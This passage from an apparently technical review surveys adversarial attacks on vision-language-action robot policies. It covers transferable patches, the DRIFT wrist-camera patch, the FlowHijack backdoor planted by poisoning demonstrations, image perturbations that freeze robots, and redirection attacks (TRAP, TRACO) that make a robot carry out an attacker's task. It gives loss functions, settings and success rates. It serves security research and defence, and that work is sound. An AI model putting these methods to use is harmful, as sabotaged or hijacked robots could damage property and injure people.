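The transfer tests did not include a random patch, but Xu and colleagues tested random patches on both policies. Average success fell by about 12 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 5 for π0. A random pattern could therefore account for only a small part of OpenVLA-OFT's losses to UPA-RFAS, but for most of the 6 to 8.5 points that π0 lost. *RefCloth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares UPA-RFAS with random patches more directly. π0 succeeded in 63.3% of episodes with a UPA-RFAS patch and 72.5% with random patches. For π0.5 the figures were 83.5%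 and 86.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Lu and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed, using the separately trained OpenVLA-OFT models and patches built on real recordings. The feature shift accounts for nearly all of the transfer. The task success rate was 61.5% under the full method, 70.8% when only the contrastive term was removed, and 85.8% when both feature terms were removed. Removing the attention term, the text-matching term or the faint perturbation changed the rate by 2 points or less, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

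The text-matching results contradict each other. The robot's task success rose to 71.3% with only action words and to 75% with only direction words, but was 63.5% without the text-matching term. An incomplete list of words shouldn't be worse for the attacker than no list. Results may vary by about 10 points between optimisation runs, which could explain the discrepancy.

### Disrupting the encoder without knowing the rest

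Xu and colleagues' Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) needs the weights of the encoders but not those of the language model or action head. It uses a contrastive loss to compare the features of each small square of the image with and without the patch. A second loss measures how much the patch changes the similarity between each image square and each word of the instruction. In OpenVLA, they found that random noise hardly changed which parts of the image the instruction's words attended to, while EDPA moved most of the attention to the patch.

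Their main tests used the victim's own encoder weights, so the attacker still knew the part of the model being attacked. In a harder test, they computed the patch on the base model that the victim's developers had started from. The patches were 50 by 50 pixels, and policies with two cameras received a separate patch in each image.

| Average failure rate | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
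| No patch | 25.3% | 2.8% | 14.7% |
| Random patch | 46.7% | 14.3% | 19.4% |
| EDPA, computed on the base model | 75.1% | 29.8% | 23.9% |
| EDPA, computed on the victim's encoder | 100% | 64.8% | 46.1% |

Fine-tuning removed much of the attack's effect. A patch made on π0's own base model raised the failure rate only 4.5 points more than a random patch did. The surrogate and victim had the same architecture, so a difference in architecture can't explain this. A company that fine-tunes a public policy therefore gains some protection from this attack even without intending to. Xu and colleagues also propose adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder as a deliberate defense.

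UADA's patches resemble robot arms, as do EDPA's. Lu and colleagues regard the resemblance in UADA's patches as a sign of overfitting and say that their own patch avoids it. Jiyuan Fu and colleagues took the opposite approach in *VLA-Hijack* (May 2026), a patch attack designed to transfer by interfering with "visual proprioception", the policy's sense of its own arm from the camera image. This may work because most policies have to locate their arm in the image, and experiments by Wang, Xu and Li suggest that UADA patches work on OpenVLA largely by imitating the arm. But those experiments covered only one model, so they don't show whether different policies represent the arm similarly enough for such a patch to transfer.

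### Larger patches and the space under an object

Patch size has a large effect on transfer. When Lu and colleagues increased the patch from 3% to 10% of the image, OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate fell from 79.8% to 20.8%. Two later attacks used much larger surfaces inside the simulated scene, so that the same object was visible to both the fixed camera and the moving wrist camera.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shares some authors with UPA-RFAS. Its Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA) places a 25-centimetre square patch under an object that the robot has to handle. The surrogate is FastWAM, a world action model, which is a type of policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. The optimiser maximises the change in the last internal features that FastWAM computes before it produces a movement, without specifying which wrong movement should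 follow.

Liu, Li and colleagues covered a 60 by 40 centimetre area with a patterned tablecloth they call RefCloth. They optimised the pattern on OpenVLA-OFT, using 296 camera frames from four tasks in the Spatial suite. They repeatedly rotated, mirrored and shifted the pattern during optimisation so that different visible parts of the cloth would all have an effect. These variations added 26.5 points to the cloth's average effect on π0 and 31.5 points on π0.5.

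| Attack and surrogate | Victim | Success with no patch | Success with a random pattern | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAPA, from FastWAM | LaWAM (world action model) | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% |
| OAPA, from FastWAM | Cosmos Policy (world action model) | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% |
| OAPA, from FastWAM | OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% |
| OAPA, from FastWAM | π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% |
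| RefCloth, from OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | 89.8% | 56.0% | 13.3% |
| RefCloth, from OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | 94.0% | 86.4% | 49.0% |

These are the clearest cases of transfer between different architectures, because every attack did far more damage than a random pattern on the same surface. The OAPA figures are for one of two versions of the patch, and the other gave similar results.

They also show that π0 isn't inherently resistant to transferred patches. It was the most affected of OAPA's four victims, and its success fell more relative to a random patch than that of FastWAM, the surrogate, which dropped from 62.3% to 35.3%. Liu, Lin and colleagues also rebuilt UPA-RFAS on FastWAM, with the same large patch under the same objects. π0's success dropped to 49%, compared with 86% or 83.5% in the original UPA-RFAS study. The two studies used different surrogates, patch sizes and positions, any of which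 could explain the difference.

The OAPA patch worked less well away from the object. Moving it from under the object to the centre of the table doubled π0's success rate to 50%. Placing it in one or the other lower corner gave success rates of 73% and 77%, about the same as with a random patch under the object. The attacker therefore needs to know roughly where the robot will work to get a strong result.

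An attacker may also be able to choose what goes wrong by choosing where to put the patch. In six tasks with two movable objects, Liu, Lin and colleagues moved the patch from under the first object to under the second without changing its pattern. The five policies, including FastWAM, completed only 10 of 300 episodes. In 87% of the failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. This fits their claim that the patch disrupts whichever object lies on it, but a robot that follows an instruction in order will usually finish the first part before failing at the second. They also didn't test a random patch under the second object for comparison.

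The attacker does not have to choose a position for the tablecloth, because it is almost always in view. It typically filled 12% to 24% of the main camera's image and 23% to 41% of the wrist camera's. Liu, Li and colleagues used a plain cloth to measure the effect of the surface alone. With it, average success fell to 75.8% for π0 and 92.8% for π0.5, but π0's success on the Long suite dropped from 79% to 43%.

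In another test on the Object suite, one of π0.5's cameras showed the adversarial pattern and the other showed a plain cloth. Success fell from 98% to 88% when the pattern appeared only in the main camera, to 75% when it appeared only in the wrist camera, and to 34% when it appeared in both. The last drop is much larger than the other two combined, so one clean view apparently lets the policy compensate for much of the damage. Tests of attacks that reach only one camera, as many of the earlier patches do, may therefore underestimate the damage a real object in the scene could do.

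The cloth's large surface explains more of RefCloth's success than the new optimisation method does. When Liu, Li and colleagues optimised the same cloth with EDPA's objective, π0 succeeded in 14.3% of episodes, almost the same as with RefCloth. The difference was larger on π0.5, which succeeded in 57% of episodes with EDPA's objective and 49% with RefCloth. They ran all the tests in simulation, where the cloth has no folds and the lighting doesn't vary as it would in a real room.

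### When the attacker sees only the first frames

An attacker may have the model but not know how the task will unfold. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of UADA, studied this situation in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. Their attacker watches the first 10 to 40 frames of an episode that can last 220 to 520 steps, computes a patch and leaves it in place for the rest of the episode.

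The method places the patch where the policy's attention to the instruction is strongest in the last observed frame. It then optimises the pattern to move the attention for nouns such as "bowl" away from the objects they name, and to push the arm in a direction that would bend its path sharply. It finds this direction by comparing 100 possible directions with the path so far.

| Average failure rate of OpenVLA | 10 frames seen | 20 frames | 30 frames | 40 frames |
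|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | 23.6% | 42.4% | 58.9% | 56.5% |
| New attack | 58.7% | 72.7% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

Thirty frames were enough for most of the effect, and computing the patch took about 50 seconds on one data-centre graphics card. The comparison between the two attacks is more reliable than the absolute figures, because the new study reports no clean success rate for its simulations, so it isn't clear how many of the failures the patch caused. UADA's failure rate on the Long suite was 12% after 10 frames, but in Xu and colleagues' tests OpenVLA failed 48% of Long episodes without any patch.

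In tests on a real arm, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 72% without a patch to 12% with a printed patch of 18 by 18 centimetres in the workspace. On a second task, it fell from 58% to 8%. Each condition had 50 trials. The drops are large, but the tests did not include a random patch of the same size for comparison.

This attack requires much less knowledge of the future than UADA, but almost as much knowledge of the policy. It uses the policy's internal attention and gradients, and the researchers say it doesn't cover fully black-box systems. They also tested it on Hume, a policy with a different architecture, where about 84% of episodes failed after 30 frames. They ran the method directly on Hume, so the result is evidence that the method generalises, not that one patch transfers between models.

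### How unrelated the victims were

The evidence is strongest for transfer to new tasks. Xu and colleagues computed EDPA patches on the Spatial suite and tested them on the other three suites. OpenVLA again failed every episode. π0 failed 48% of episodes, slightly fewer than the 52% it failed with patches made for those suites. OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate dropped more, from 73% to 55%. RefCloth also lowered success rates on most tasks outside its training set.

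Attacks transfer less predictably to a related model that has been fine-tuned. Success depends on how much training the surrogate and the victim share. Tae and Lee found that attacks transferred poorly between π0 and π0.5, even though the two models have the same developer and similar designs.

The strongest results for unrelated architectures need qualifying because all of the policies had learned LIBERO tasks. They had seen the same simulated arm, objects and camera positions, which may have led them to rely on similar visual cues. UPA-RFAS offers some evidence for this. The success rate of the jointly trained OpenVLA-OFT fell to 6% when the surrogate had also learned from LIBERO, but only to 40% when the surrogate had learned solely from real recordings.

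A harder test would use a surrogate and a victim with different robots, scenes and training data. Lu and colleagues came closest when they tested a printed patch on a real robot, which they describe as a black-box test. The robot failed every time in three tasks with three repetitions each, wherever they put the patch. But they give no success rate without the patch and don't name the policy that controlled the robot, so we can't tell how different the victim was from the surrogate.

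## Flow-matching policies that looked robust until the attack was redesigned

π0 barely reacted to patches built on OpenVLA, and it had also done well in a benchmark of more ordinary disturbances. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, tested several policies on LIBERO under 17 kinds of disturbance and found π0 the most robust. In August 2026 Tae and Lee argued that π0 only looked robust because earlier attacks ignored the way it produces movements. Their attack, DRIFT, uses a patch that covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image, and π0 failed almost every task with it in view.

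### What the benchmark tested

Five of the 17 disturbances alter the robot's commands after the policy has chosen them, for example by adding a constant offset. Six alter the camera images. Three change the surroundings, with a push against the robot, extra objects or different lighting, and three reword the instruction or add irrelevant text. Averaged over all 17, π0 completed 62.6% of episodes and OpenVLA 34.4%. The results for the camera images show a similar gap, with one exception:

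| Change to the camera image | Success of π0 | Success of OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Strong random noise on every pixel | 51.4% | 0.8% |
| Dead pixels (10% of the image) | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Blur | 93.7% | 59.3% |
| Random changes of colour and brightness | 61.7% | 31.0% |
| Rotation by up to 20 degrees | 73.3% | 22.3% |
| Shift by up to 15% of the image | 74.6% | 42.9% |

OpenVLA is also weaker without any disturbance. π0 completed 96% of undisturbed episodes. Guo and colleagues don't report this figure for OpenVLA, but Kim and colleagues measured 76.5%. By these numbers, π0 kept about 65% of its normal success rate under disturbance and OpenVLA about 45%, so π0 was still more robust.

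The way π0 generates movements may be one reason it looked robust. Guo and colleagues compared π0 with π0-FAST, which has the same vision-language model but produces movements as tokens. π0's success rate was 5.1 points higher. The much larger gap to OpenVLA is harder to explain because π0 and OpenVLA also differ in their cameras and training data.

None of the 17 disturbances used the policy's gradients. Even the benchmark's "adversarial prompts" contain typing errors and irrelevant remarks rather than text optimised to mislead the policy. Random noise pushes an image in an arbitrary direction, and most directions have little effect on the network, whereas an attacker searches for one with a large effect. The benchmark therefore measured how well the policies tolerate accidental disturbances, and Guo and colleagues used it to develop a training method against them. A high score is only weak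 evidence that a policy would withstand deliberate attacks.

### An earlier attack on diffusion policies

*Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) had already found this difference in diffusion policies, which are close relatives of flow-matching policies. A diffusion policy also starts from random noise, but at each step its network estimates the noise in the current action and removes some of it. The obvious attack computes gradients from the final action back through every step. This is slow, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the randomness in each run also makes it less effective.

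DP-Attacker works on one denoising step at a time, picked at random for each update. It takes an action that the policy would normally choose, adds a known amount of noise, and looks for an image change that makes the network mispredict this noise.

In a simulated task of lifting a block, the policy succeeded in all 50 episodes, with or without random image noise. An attack through the whole chain took about 70 seconds to compute and didn't lower the success rate. DP-Attacker took about two seconds and lowered the rate to 62%. When the attacker aimed for a specific wrong movement, success fell to 52% with the whole-chain attack and 2% with DP-Attacker.

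These attacks changed every pixel slightly and had to be recomputed for each camera image. Chen and colleagues also tried printed-style patches in the simulator, with mixed results. One of two policies for the lifting task still succeeded every time despite the patches.

### Optimising a patch for the first step

Tae and Lee applied a similar idea to π0, but they always attacked the first of its ten steps. DRIFT looks for the patch that most changes the velocity v at the starting noise A₀:

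L_DRIFT = E ‖v(A₀, o⁺) − v(A₀, o)‖²

Here o is a normal observation and o⁺ is the same observation with the patch. Both velocities use the same noise, so only the patch can make them differ. The loss rewards a change in any direction, so the attack is untargeted.

The optimiser starts from a plain grey square and makes 500 updates, using 696 wrist-camera frames from the Spatial suite. Each update moves every colour value up or down by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the sign of its gradient. Because the first step of the path doesn't depend on earlier ones, each update needs only one pass through the velocity network, instead of the ten needed to attack the whole path.

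The attacker targets the first step when computing the patch, but the patch stays in the wrist image while the robot runs, and π0 uses that image for all ten steps.

Tae and Lee report relative attack success rates, based on clean success rates of 95% for π0 and 97.3% for π0.5.

| Average relative attack success rate | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| UADA, adapted | 13.2% | 30.5% |
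| EDPA | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The patches for π0 were 32 pixels wide, except for EDPA's, which had no effect at that size and needed 64 pixels. All the patches for π0.5 were 64 pixels wide, covering about 8% of the wrist image. For π0, DRIFT's 99.8% means about 2 successful episodes in 1,200. The random patch covered the same part of the gripper and did little harm, so the damage came from the pattern. DRIFT's patch also worked equally well on the three suites that Tae and Lee hadn't used to optimise it.

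The comparison with UADA needs some care, partly because Tae and Lee had to replace its original loss, which requires action bins. The new loss maximises the change in the final movements, computed through all ten steps. On π0.5 the results varied widely between the three runs. On the Spatial suite they averaged 34.7% with a standard deviation of 46.2 points, which suggests that one patch was very damaging and two did little. An attack on the final movement can therefore sometimes break π0.5, and part of DRIFT's advantage is that it works every time.

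### How an early error reaches the final movement

Tae and Lee also optimised a separate patch for each of the ten steps. A patch aimed at any one of the first six steps made nearly all tasks fail, while a patch aimed at one of the last four had almost no effect. Their explanation is that each step starts where the previous one ended, so a wrong first velocity changes the starting point of all nine later steps.

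In the earlier example, the noise is 1.0, the right action is 0.2 and each of the ten steps should add −0.08. If an attack changes the first velocity from −0.8 to 0.2, the first step leads to 1.02 instead of 0.92. If the other nine steps still add −0.08 each, the action ends at 0.3, so the error is still 0.1.

The error can also shrink, though, because the network recalculates the velocity at every step. If only one action fits the observation, an ideal network moves the action towards 0.2 from any point. From 1.02, it would take nine slightly longer steps of −0.091 and still reach 0.2. The error can grow only if the altered path leads towards a different action. This could happen when the demonstrations contain several ways of moving, such as passing a cup on the left or the right, and the first steps determine which one the policy follows.

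In π0, Tae and Lee showed the network the patch during a single step and the clean image during the others. When the patch appeared in an early step, the velocity error shrank and then grew again about threefold, even though the later steps used clean images. This supports their explanation, but they measured velocities rather than task failures. In the main tests, the patch is visible during all ten steps, so it may also disrupt the later ones directly.

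### Why a patch for more steps is weaker

Optimising a patch for several early steps at once weakened the attack on π0, with the success rate falling from 99.8% for one step to 77.5% for three and 79.7% for five. Tae and Lee attribute the drop to gradient conflict. A multi-step attack adds together each step's gradient with respect to the patch, and these gradients can point in different directions.

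The gradients for the first and last steps have a cosine of about −0.35, which means that they partly oppose each other. If both have length 1, the length of their sum is

√(1 + 1 + 2 · (−0.35)) = √1.3 ≈ 1.14

Two unit-length gradients pointing in the same direction would have a sum of length 2, so the actual sum has about 57% of the maximum length. When Tae and Lee added the gradients of all ten steps, the sum had 45% of its maximum length.

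The optimiser uses only the sign of each gradient value, so the shorter length does no harm by itself. Halving all the values would produce exactly the same update. The conflict does harm by changing some of the signs. If one step's gradient would brighten a pixel and another's would darken it, the update follows the larger gradient, and the patch becomes less effective against the step with the smaller one.

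Tae and Lee tested their explanation with PCGrad, a method that removes the part of each gradient that opposes another. It raised the attack success rate from 92% to 100% for three steps and from 77% to 100% for five. This is good evidence that conflict weakens these patches, even though the three-step gradients kept 94% of their combined length before the correction. For all ten steps, PCGrad raised the rate only from 14.9% to 30.9%. Tae and Lee say that it can't fully remove such severe conflicts, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

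The size of the effect is also uncertain. The supplement reports 92% for the uncorrected three-step attack, while the main results report 77.5%. The standard deviation between runs of this attack was 28 points on the Goal suite alone.

### A backdoor that needs more of the early steps

DRIFT builds on an idea from *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which planted a backdoor in π0 by changing its early velocities. The attacker fine-tunes the public weights with altered demonstrations, then publishes the result as an improved policy. The poisoning rate is 10%, or five demonstrations per task. The trigger is part of the scene, such as an upside-down cup or an object in the background.

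For observations o⁺ that contain the trigger, the attacker adds this loss to the normal training:

L_BD = E ‖v(A(τ), o⁺) − (A* − ε)‖²

The attack uses π0's usual training loss, with the attacker's action A* in place of the demonstrated one. A* is either a fixed pose or the correct action plus a constant offset. The attacker applies the loss only for τ between 0 and a limit τ₀, the early part of the path from noise to action.

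An and colleagues tested different limits τ₀ on the Goal suite, using the constant offset. Their attack success rate, the share of tasks that fail with the trigger present, was 23.9% for τ₀ = 0.1, 57.4% for 0.2 and 100% for 0.4. With ten steps from noise to action, a limit of 0.1 covers little more than the first step, so the backdoor needs several early steps, whereas DRIFT needs only one.

Both groups think that a narrow range gives too little training signal to teach the network a new set of velocities. A patch doesn't have to teach the network anything, because the network's weights stay fixed. Another possible reason is that An and colleagues don't train the backdoor directly beyond the limit τ₀, so the later velocities may still point towards the correct action and undo a small early error. The DRIFT patch stays in view for all ten steps and could keep interfering with this correction.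 Neither group reports how often tasks fail when only the first step goes wrong, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

With τ₀ = 0.4 and the constant offset, the two kinds of scene trigger made between 64% and 100% of tasks fail, depending on the suite. Clean success rates stayed within 3.4 points of the original policy. An upside-down cup activated the backdoor, but only about 10% of tasks failed when the cup was upright or on its side. These rates count every failure, so they don't show that the arm followed the attacker's offset.

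Later fine-tuning on clean data weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. After 10,000 steps, the failure rate with the trigger dropped from 100% to 67.7% on the Goal suite and from 73.3% to 55.6% on the Spatial suite. An and colleagues also tried the attack on a real Franka arm. In one example, a white bag in the background made the arm stop short of an ink bottle and close its gripper on air. They report consistent failures on this arm but give no rates.

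### The gripper closes too early

Tae and Lee traced five failed episodes under DRIFT in detail, and the failures looked alike. The policy closed the gripper within the first seven movements (3.8 on average), while the clean policy waited until it reached the bowl, around movement 46. The arm kept moving for about 40 centimetres, but its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 centimetres. Tae and Lee call this a phantom grasp. The loss function has no gripper-specific term, so the policy's own learned behaviour must determine the form of the failure.

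They also measured how strongly the word "bowl" in the instruction attends to different parts of the wrist image. The area where the patch is placed received 1.7% of this attention without the patch and 28% to 33% with it. The measurement, taken at three moments in a single task, shows that the patch draws attention away from the rest of the image, but not that this causes the gripper to close.

### A sharp threshold, and a filter that helps

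Tae and Lee then limited how far the patch's colours could move from their starting values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 0.05 kept the attack success rate at or below 8.2%, while a limit of 0.1 raised it to 97%. A test just below such a sharp threshold would make a policy look robust, although a slightly stronger version of the same attack would break it. Robustness tests therefore need to cover a range of attack strengths.

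JPEG compression was surprisingly effective against DRIFT. Light compression left the attack largely intact on the Spatial and Object suites. Strong compression cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 12% on all suites except Long, where it levelled off at 16% to 21%. The policy's clean success rate ranged from 71% to 100% across the settings. The attack success rate doesn't reflect the drop in clean success caused by compression, because Tae and Lee calculate it relative to the clean success rate at the same compression.

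An adaptive attack that included the compression in its optimisation raised the attack success rate from 2% to 28.7% at a medium quality setting. Compression still prevented most of the damage, but this was only one attempt to get around it, and a better attack might do more. The earlier test of image filters on OpenVLA included no adaptive attack.

### What the attacker still needs

DRIFT requires white-box access, which Tae and Lee had because the weights they attacked are public. Patches transferred poorly between models. A 64-pixel patch made on π0 had an attack success rate of 8.9% on π0.5, hardly more than the 6.5% for a random patch of that size. A patch made on π0.5 reached 24.7% on π0, but they give no result for a random 64-pixel patch on π0. They didn't test whether a patch made on public weights still works after someone fine-tunes the policy for their own robot.

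Liu, Lin and colleagues later used DRIFT as a comparison attack on two world action models, with the patch fixed in the scene. FastWAM completed 40.8% of episodes with the DRIFT patch and 62.3% with a random patch, while LaWAM completed 56% and 92.3%, respectively. DRIFT harms other kinds of policy too, but it did not cause the near-total failure seen in π0.

Tae and Lee describe the patch as a sticker for the gripper, but they never printed it. They used software to paste it into the same place in every simulated wrist image. A fixed position is more realistic here than for a patch on a table, because the wrist camera moves with the gripper. However, a real sticker would still look different depending on the lighting, the printer's colours and the camera's image processing. Such changes could matter, since JPEG compression stopped most of the attack by discarding fine detail. DRIFT shows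 that π0's network can be highly sensitive to a small patch, but the patch's effect on a physical robot remains untested.

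## Images that freeze the robot or send it to another goal

DRIFT made π0 fail almost every task, but how it failed depended on the policy's learned behavior. An attacker who wants more control may try to freeze the robot, so that it stands still whatever the user asks. It is harder to redirect the robot so that it completes a different task chosen by the attacker.

An image classifier makes one decision per picture, so an attacker only has to make it output "toaster" once. Making a robot put a bowl on a plate takes a series of different movements (reaching, grasping, lifting, carrying, aligning and releasing), and each has to suit the position in which the last one left the arm. If an attack got each of these six stages right 90% of the time, it would complete the whole task in only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of episodes. Making the task fail is easier, because the attacker only has to disrupt one stage.

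Freezing lies between the two because the attacker needs a particular output, but the same one at every step, much like the constant target of TMA, the targeted patch attack on OpenVLA. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *FreezeVLA* that a moving arm often changes the camera's view, which spoils the perturbation. A motionless arm keeps receiving nearly the same image, which helps the attack keep working.

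### One image for every instruction

The FreezeVLA attacker has the policy's weights and can slightly alter every pixel of the camera image, but doesn't know what the user will ask. The attack raises the probability of a token that results in no movement. In OpenVLA this is a "do nothing" token, and in SpatialVLA and π0 it is the token that ends an action sequence. The original π0 has no action tokens, so the π0 results are probably for π0-FAST.

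For a camera image x, the attack searches for an altered image x′ that freezes the policy even under the set of instructions P that resists freezing most:

min over x′, max over P:  Σ −log Pr(freeze | x′, p)

The sum runs over the instructions p in P, and no colour value may change by more than 4/255, about 1.6% of its range.

The search starts with 20 instructions and alternates between two steps. First it replaces the most influential word in each instruction with a synonym if that makes freezing less likely. Then it adjusts the image to freeze the policy under all 20 new instructions. The instructions can stop making sense. In one example, "put the bowl on the scale" became "put the bowl on the weighing machine" and later "put the bowl on the see cable car".

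| Share of images that froze the policy | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Optimised for one instruction | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| Optimised for 20 randomly chosen instructions | 49.0% | 92.0% | 25.4% |
| Optimised for 20 instructions from a language model | 70.1% | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| The same, with synonym swaps (full FreezeVLA) | 73.3% | 95.4% | 59.8% |

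Most of the improvement comes from using many varied instructions. The synonym swaps added 2 to 11 points when a language model had written the instructions, but 16 points for SpatialVLA and 29 for π0 when the instructions were random. This suggests that the swaps help mainly by adding variety.

In these tests the robot only stopped, so the figures are evidence of freezing, not redirection. They are per image rather than per episode, and all the tests were in simulation. The size of the allowed change matters a great deal, as it did for DRIFT. On SpatialVLA, a limit of 1/255 almost never froze the policy, while 8/255 froze it more than 95% of the time.

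### Forcing one movement with an ordinary-looking picture

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used patches to force one of two behaviours, standing still or moving forward. Their attack, DURA, has to solve a problem that doesn't arise with classifiers. A toaster has a characteristic appearance, so a patch can simply contain toaster-like features. "Move forward" doesn't look like anything, and which image produces it depends on the scene, the instruction and the position of the arm. DURA therefore optimises a single patch over many frames and instructions, to bring the predicted action a close to the target a*:

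L = average over frames of Σ wᵢ · (aᵢ − aᵢ*)²

The weights w are 1 for changes in position, 0.5 for rotation and 0.2 for the gripper. The search is limited to pictures that an image generator can produce, so the patch looks like a picture of something.

A black-box attacker sees only the actions that the policy returns, so the loss compares those actions with the target. Without gradients, the attacker tries 2,048 variations of the patch in each update and moves towards those that bring the action closer to the target. This takes about 205,000 queries over 100 updates. The attacker needs no surrogate model, but needs prolonged access to the victim or an identical copy.

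Han and colleagues count an attack as successful when the robot fails the user's task, so their attack success rates don't show what the robot did instead. OpenVLA failed every episode with a white-box patch and 86% with a black-box patch, compared with 39.5% with an ordinary picture in the same place and 23.5% with nothing there. π0-FAST failed every episode with either kind of patch, compared with 20.8% with the ordinary picture.

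OpenVLA did what the attacker wanted in 82% of steps with the white-box patch, 67% with the black-box patch and 25% with no patch. The attacker therefore controlled most of the movements when a patch was present, but Han and colleagues don't report this share for an ordinary picture, which may also make the robot hesitate. A real Franka arm stopped putting a slice of bread in a basket when the printed patch came into view, carried on when the researchers removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. They give no success rate for this demonstration, and the robot only stopped rather than completing a task for the attacker.

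### Changing the plan before the robot acts

Some policies produce an intermediate plan before they move, as π0.5 does with its subtasks. Researchers have argued that such reasoning makes robots safer and easier to interpret. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked this reasoning in three policies with different kinds of plan: InstructVLA writes subtasks in words, GraspVLA predicts a box around the object to grasp, and MolmoAct predicts the path the gripper should take through the image.

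An initial test paired the plan for one object with the instruction for another to measure how much the plan matters. GraspVLA completed the planned task in 94.2% of episodes and never completed the instructed one. The plan and the instruction influenced the other two policies about equally.

TRAP uses a patch to change the plan while the user's instruction stays the same. Its main loss is

L = −Σ log P(rₜ* | r*₍<t₎, patched image, user's instruction) + λ · L_action

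The tokens r* are the plan that the policy produces in the same scene when given the attacker's instruction. L_action measures how far the movement is from the one produced with that plan, and λ sets the weight of this term. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the robot completes the attacker's task, such as picking up a can when the user asked for an orange.

| Attacker's task completed | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA | Average |
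|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Patch that matches movements only | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0% | 5.5% |
| Patch that matches the plan only | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% | 40.9% |
| Patch that matches both (TRAP) | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% | 52.5% |

The patches worked almost as well when the objects were in new positions, averaging 51.6%. Changing the plan wasn't always enough to make the robot carry it out. With the plan-only patch, InstructVLA could write the attacker's subtask, but its movements often became repetitive and it rarely completed anything.

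The effect on MolmoAct depended on patch size. With a patch covering about 1.9% of the image, it mostly did what the user asked. At 2.6% it hardly moved, and only larger patches turned it towards the attacker's task. A partly effective redirection attack can therefore look like a freezing attack.

In a test on a real robot arm, the user told GraspVLA to pick up a carrot, while the attacker wanted it to pick up a knife. A printed patch changed the model's plan at least once in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 5. With so few trials, the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. In a second setup, where objects stood on the patch, the robot completed the attacker's task in 19 of 50 trials.

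### What a recording leaves out

TRAP takes its target plans and movements from recordings made before the optimisation starts. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* that such targets go out of date as soon as the attack begins to work. Suppose the gripper in the recording is 10 centimetres to the left of a milk carton and then moves 10 centimetres right. If the gripper has drifted to 13 centimetres left of the carton under attack, a perturbation that reproduces the recorded movement perfectly leaves it 3 centimetres short.

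Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, express this as a bound. Let dₖ be the distance at step k between the attacked robot's state and that of a robot which reaches the attacker's goal, and let εₖ be the error in the attacked robot's action at that step. Then

dₖ₊₁ ≤ α·dₖ + L·εₖ

where α limits how much an existing deviation can grow in one step and L limits how much an action error adds. With α = 1.1 and L = 1, an error of 1 centimetre in the first of 20 steps can grow to 1.1¹⁹ ≈ 6 centimetres by the end, while the same error in the last step stays at 1 centimetre. The bound allows for the worst case, and a real policy may correct part of the error. What matters for the attacker is that εₖ depends on the states that the attacked robot actually reaches, and a recording of an undisturbed robot doesn't contain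 them.

In one scene that Ye and colleagues describe, three perturbations optimised on recordings reproduced the recorded actions more accurately than the team's own attack did, but all three failed when the robot ran.

### Running the robot between updates

Their method, TRACO, alternates between running the robot and improving the perturbation δ. In each round, the policy receives the user's instruction and perturbed images, and TRACO stores the clean image oᵢ of every state the robot reaches. It then asks the same policy what it would do in selected states if it had a clean image and the attacker's instruction. The answers become the new targets:

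ℓᵢ(δ) = D( π(oᵢ with δ, user's instruction), π(oᵢ, attacker's instruction) )

D measures the difference between the two outputs. For a policy that predicts movements directly, D is the squared difference. For a flow-matching policy, D compares velocities at the same points between noise and action. In the milk example, the policy would now give a target of 13 centimetres to the right, because its input reflects the gripper's real position.

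The choice of states matters because one perturbation affects the whole episode. An update that improves the grasp may spoil the approach that brought the gripper to the object. TRACO compares the gripper's position at regular intervals with a successful run of the attacker's task. The last point before the two paths first differ by more than 4 centimetres is the frontier, F, and the earlier points form the prefix, P. The loss combines the average error at the frontier with the average error over the prefix:

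L = ½ (ℓ_F² + ℓ_P²)

The gradient is ℓ_F·∇ℓ_F + ℓ_P·∇ℓ_P, where ℓ_F is the frontier error and ℓ_P is the prefix error, so each error's gradient is weighted by that error's current size. If the frontier error is 0.4 and the prefix error is 0.1, the frontier gradient gets four times the weight. When an update starts to damage the earlier movements, the prefix error rises and its weight increases.

### How much more often the robot completes the attacker's task

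Ye and colleagues tested TRACO in LIBERO on five policies. Two of these, PI and OFT, follow the designs of π0 and OpenVLA-OFT respectively but use newer vision-language models. In one task pair, the attack had to make the robot switch on a stove instead of placing cream cheese in a bowl. For each policy and task pair, the researchers optimised one perturbation on ten arrangements of the scene and tested it on ten new ones. The full-image perturbations could change each colour value by up to 8/255, twice FreezeVLA's limit, and the patches covered about 3.5% of the image.

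| Attacker's task completed, new arrangements | Full image, fixed targets | Full image, TRACO | Patch, fixed targets | Patch, TRACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI (flow matching) | 45.6% | 79.6% | 54.0% | 67.2% |
| GR00T (flow matching) | 60.0% | 93.6% | 39.6% | 48.0% |
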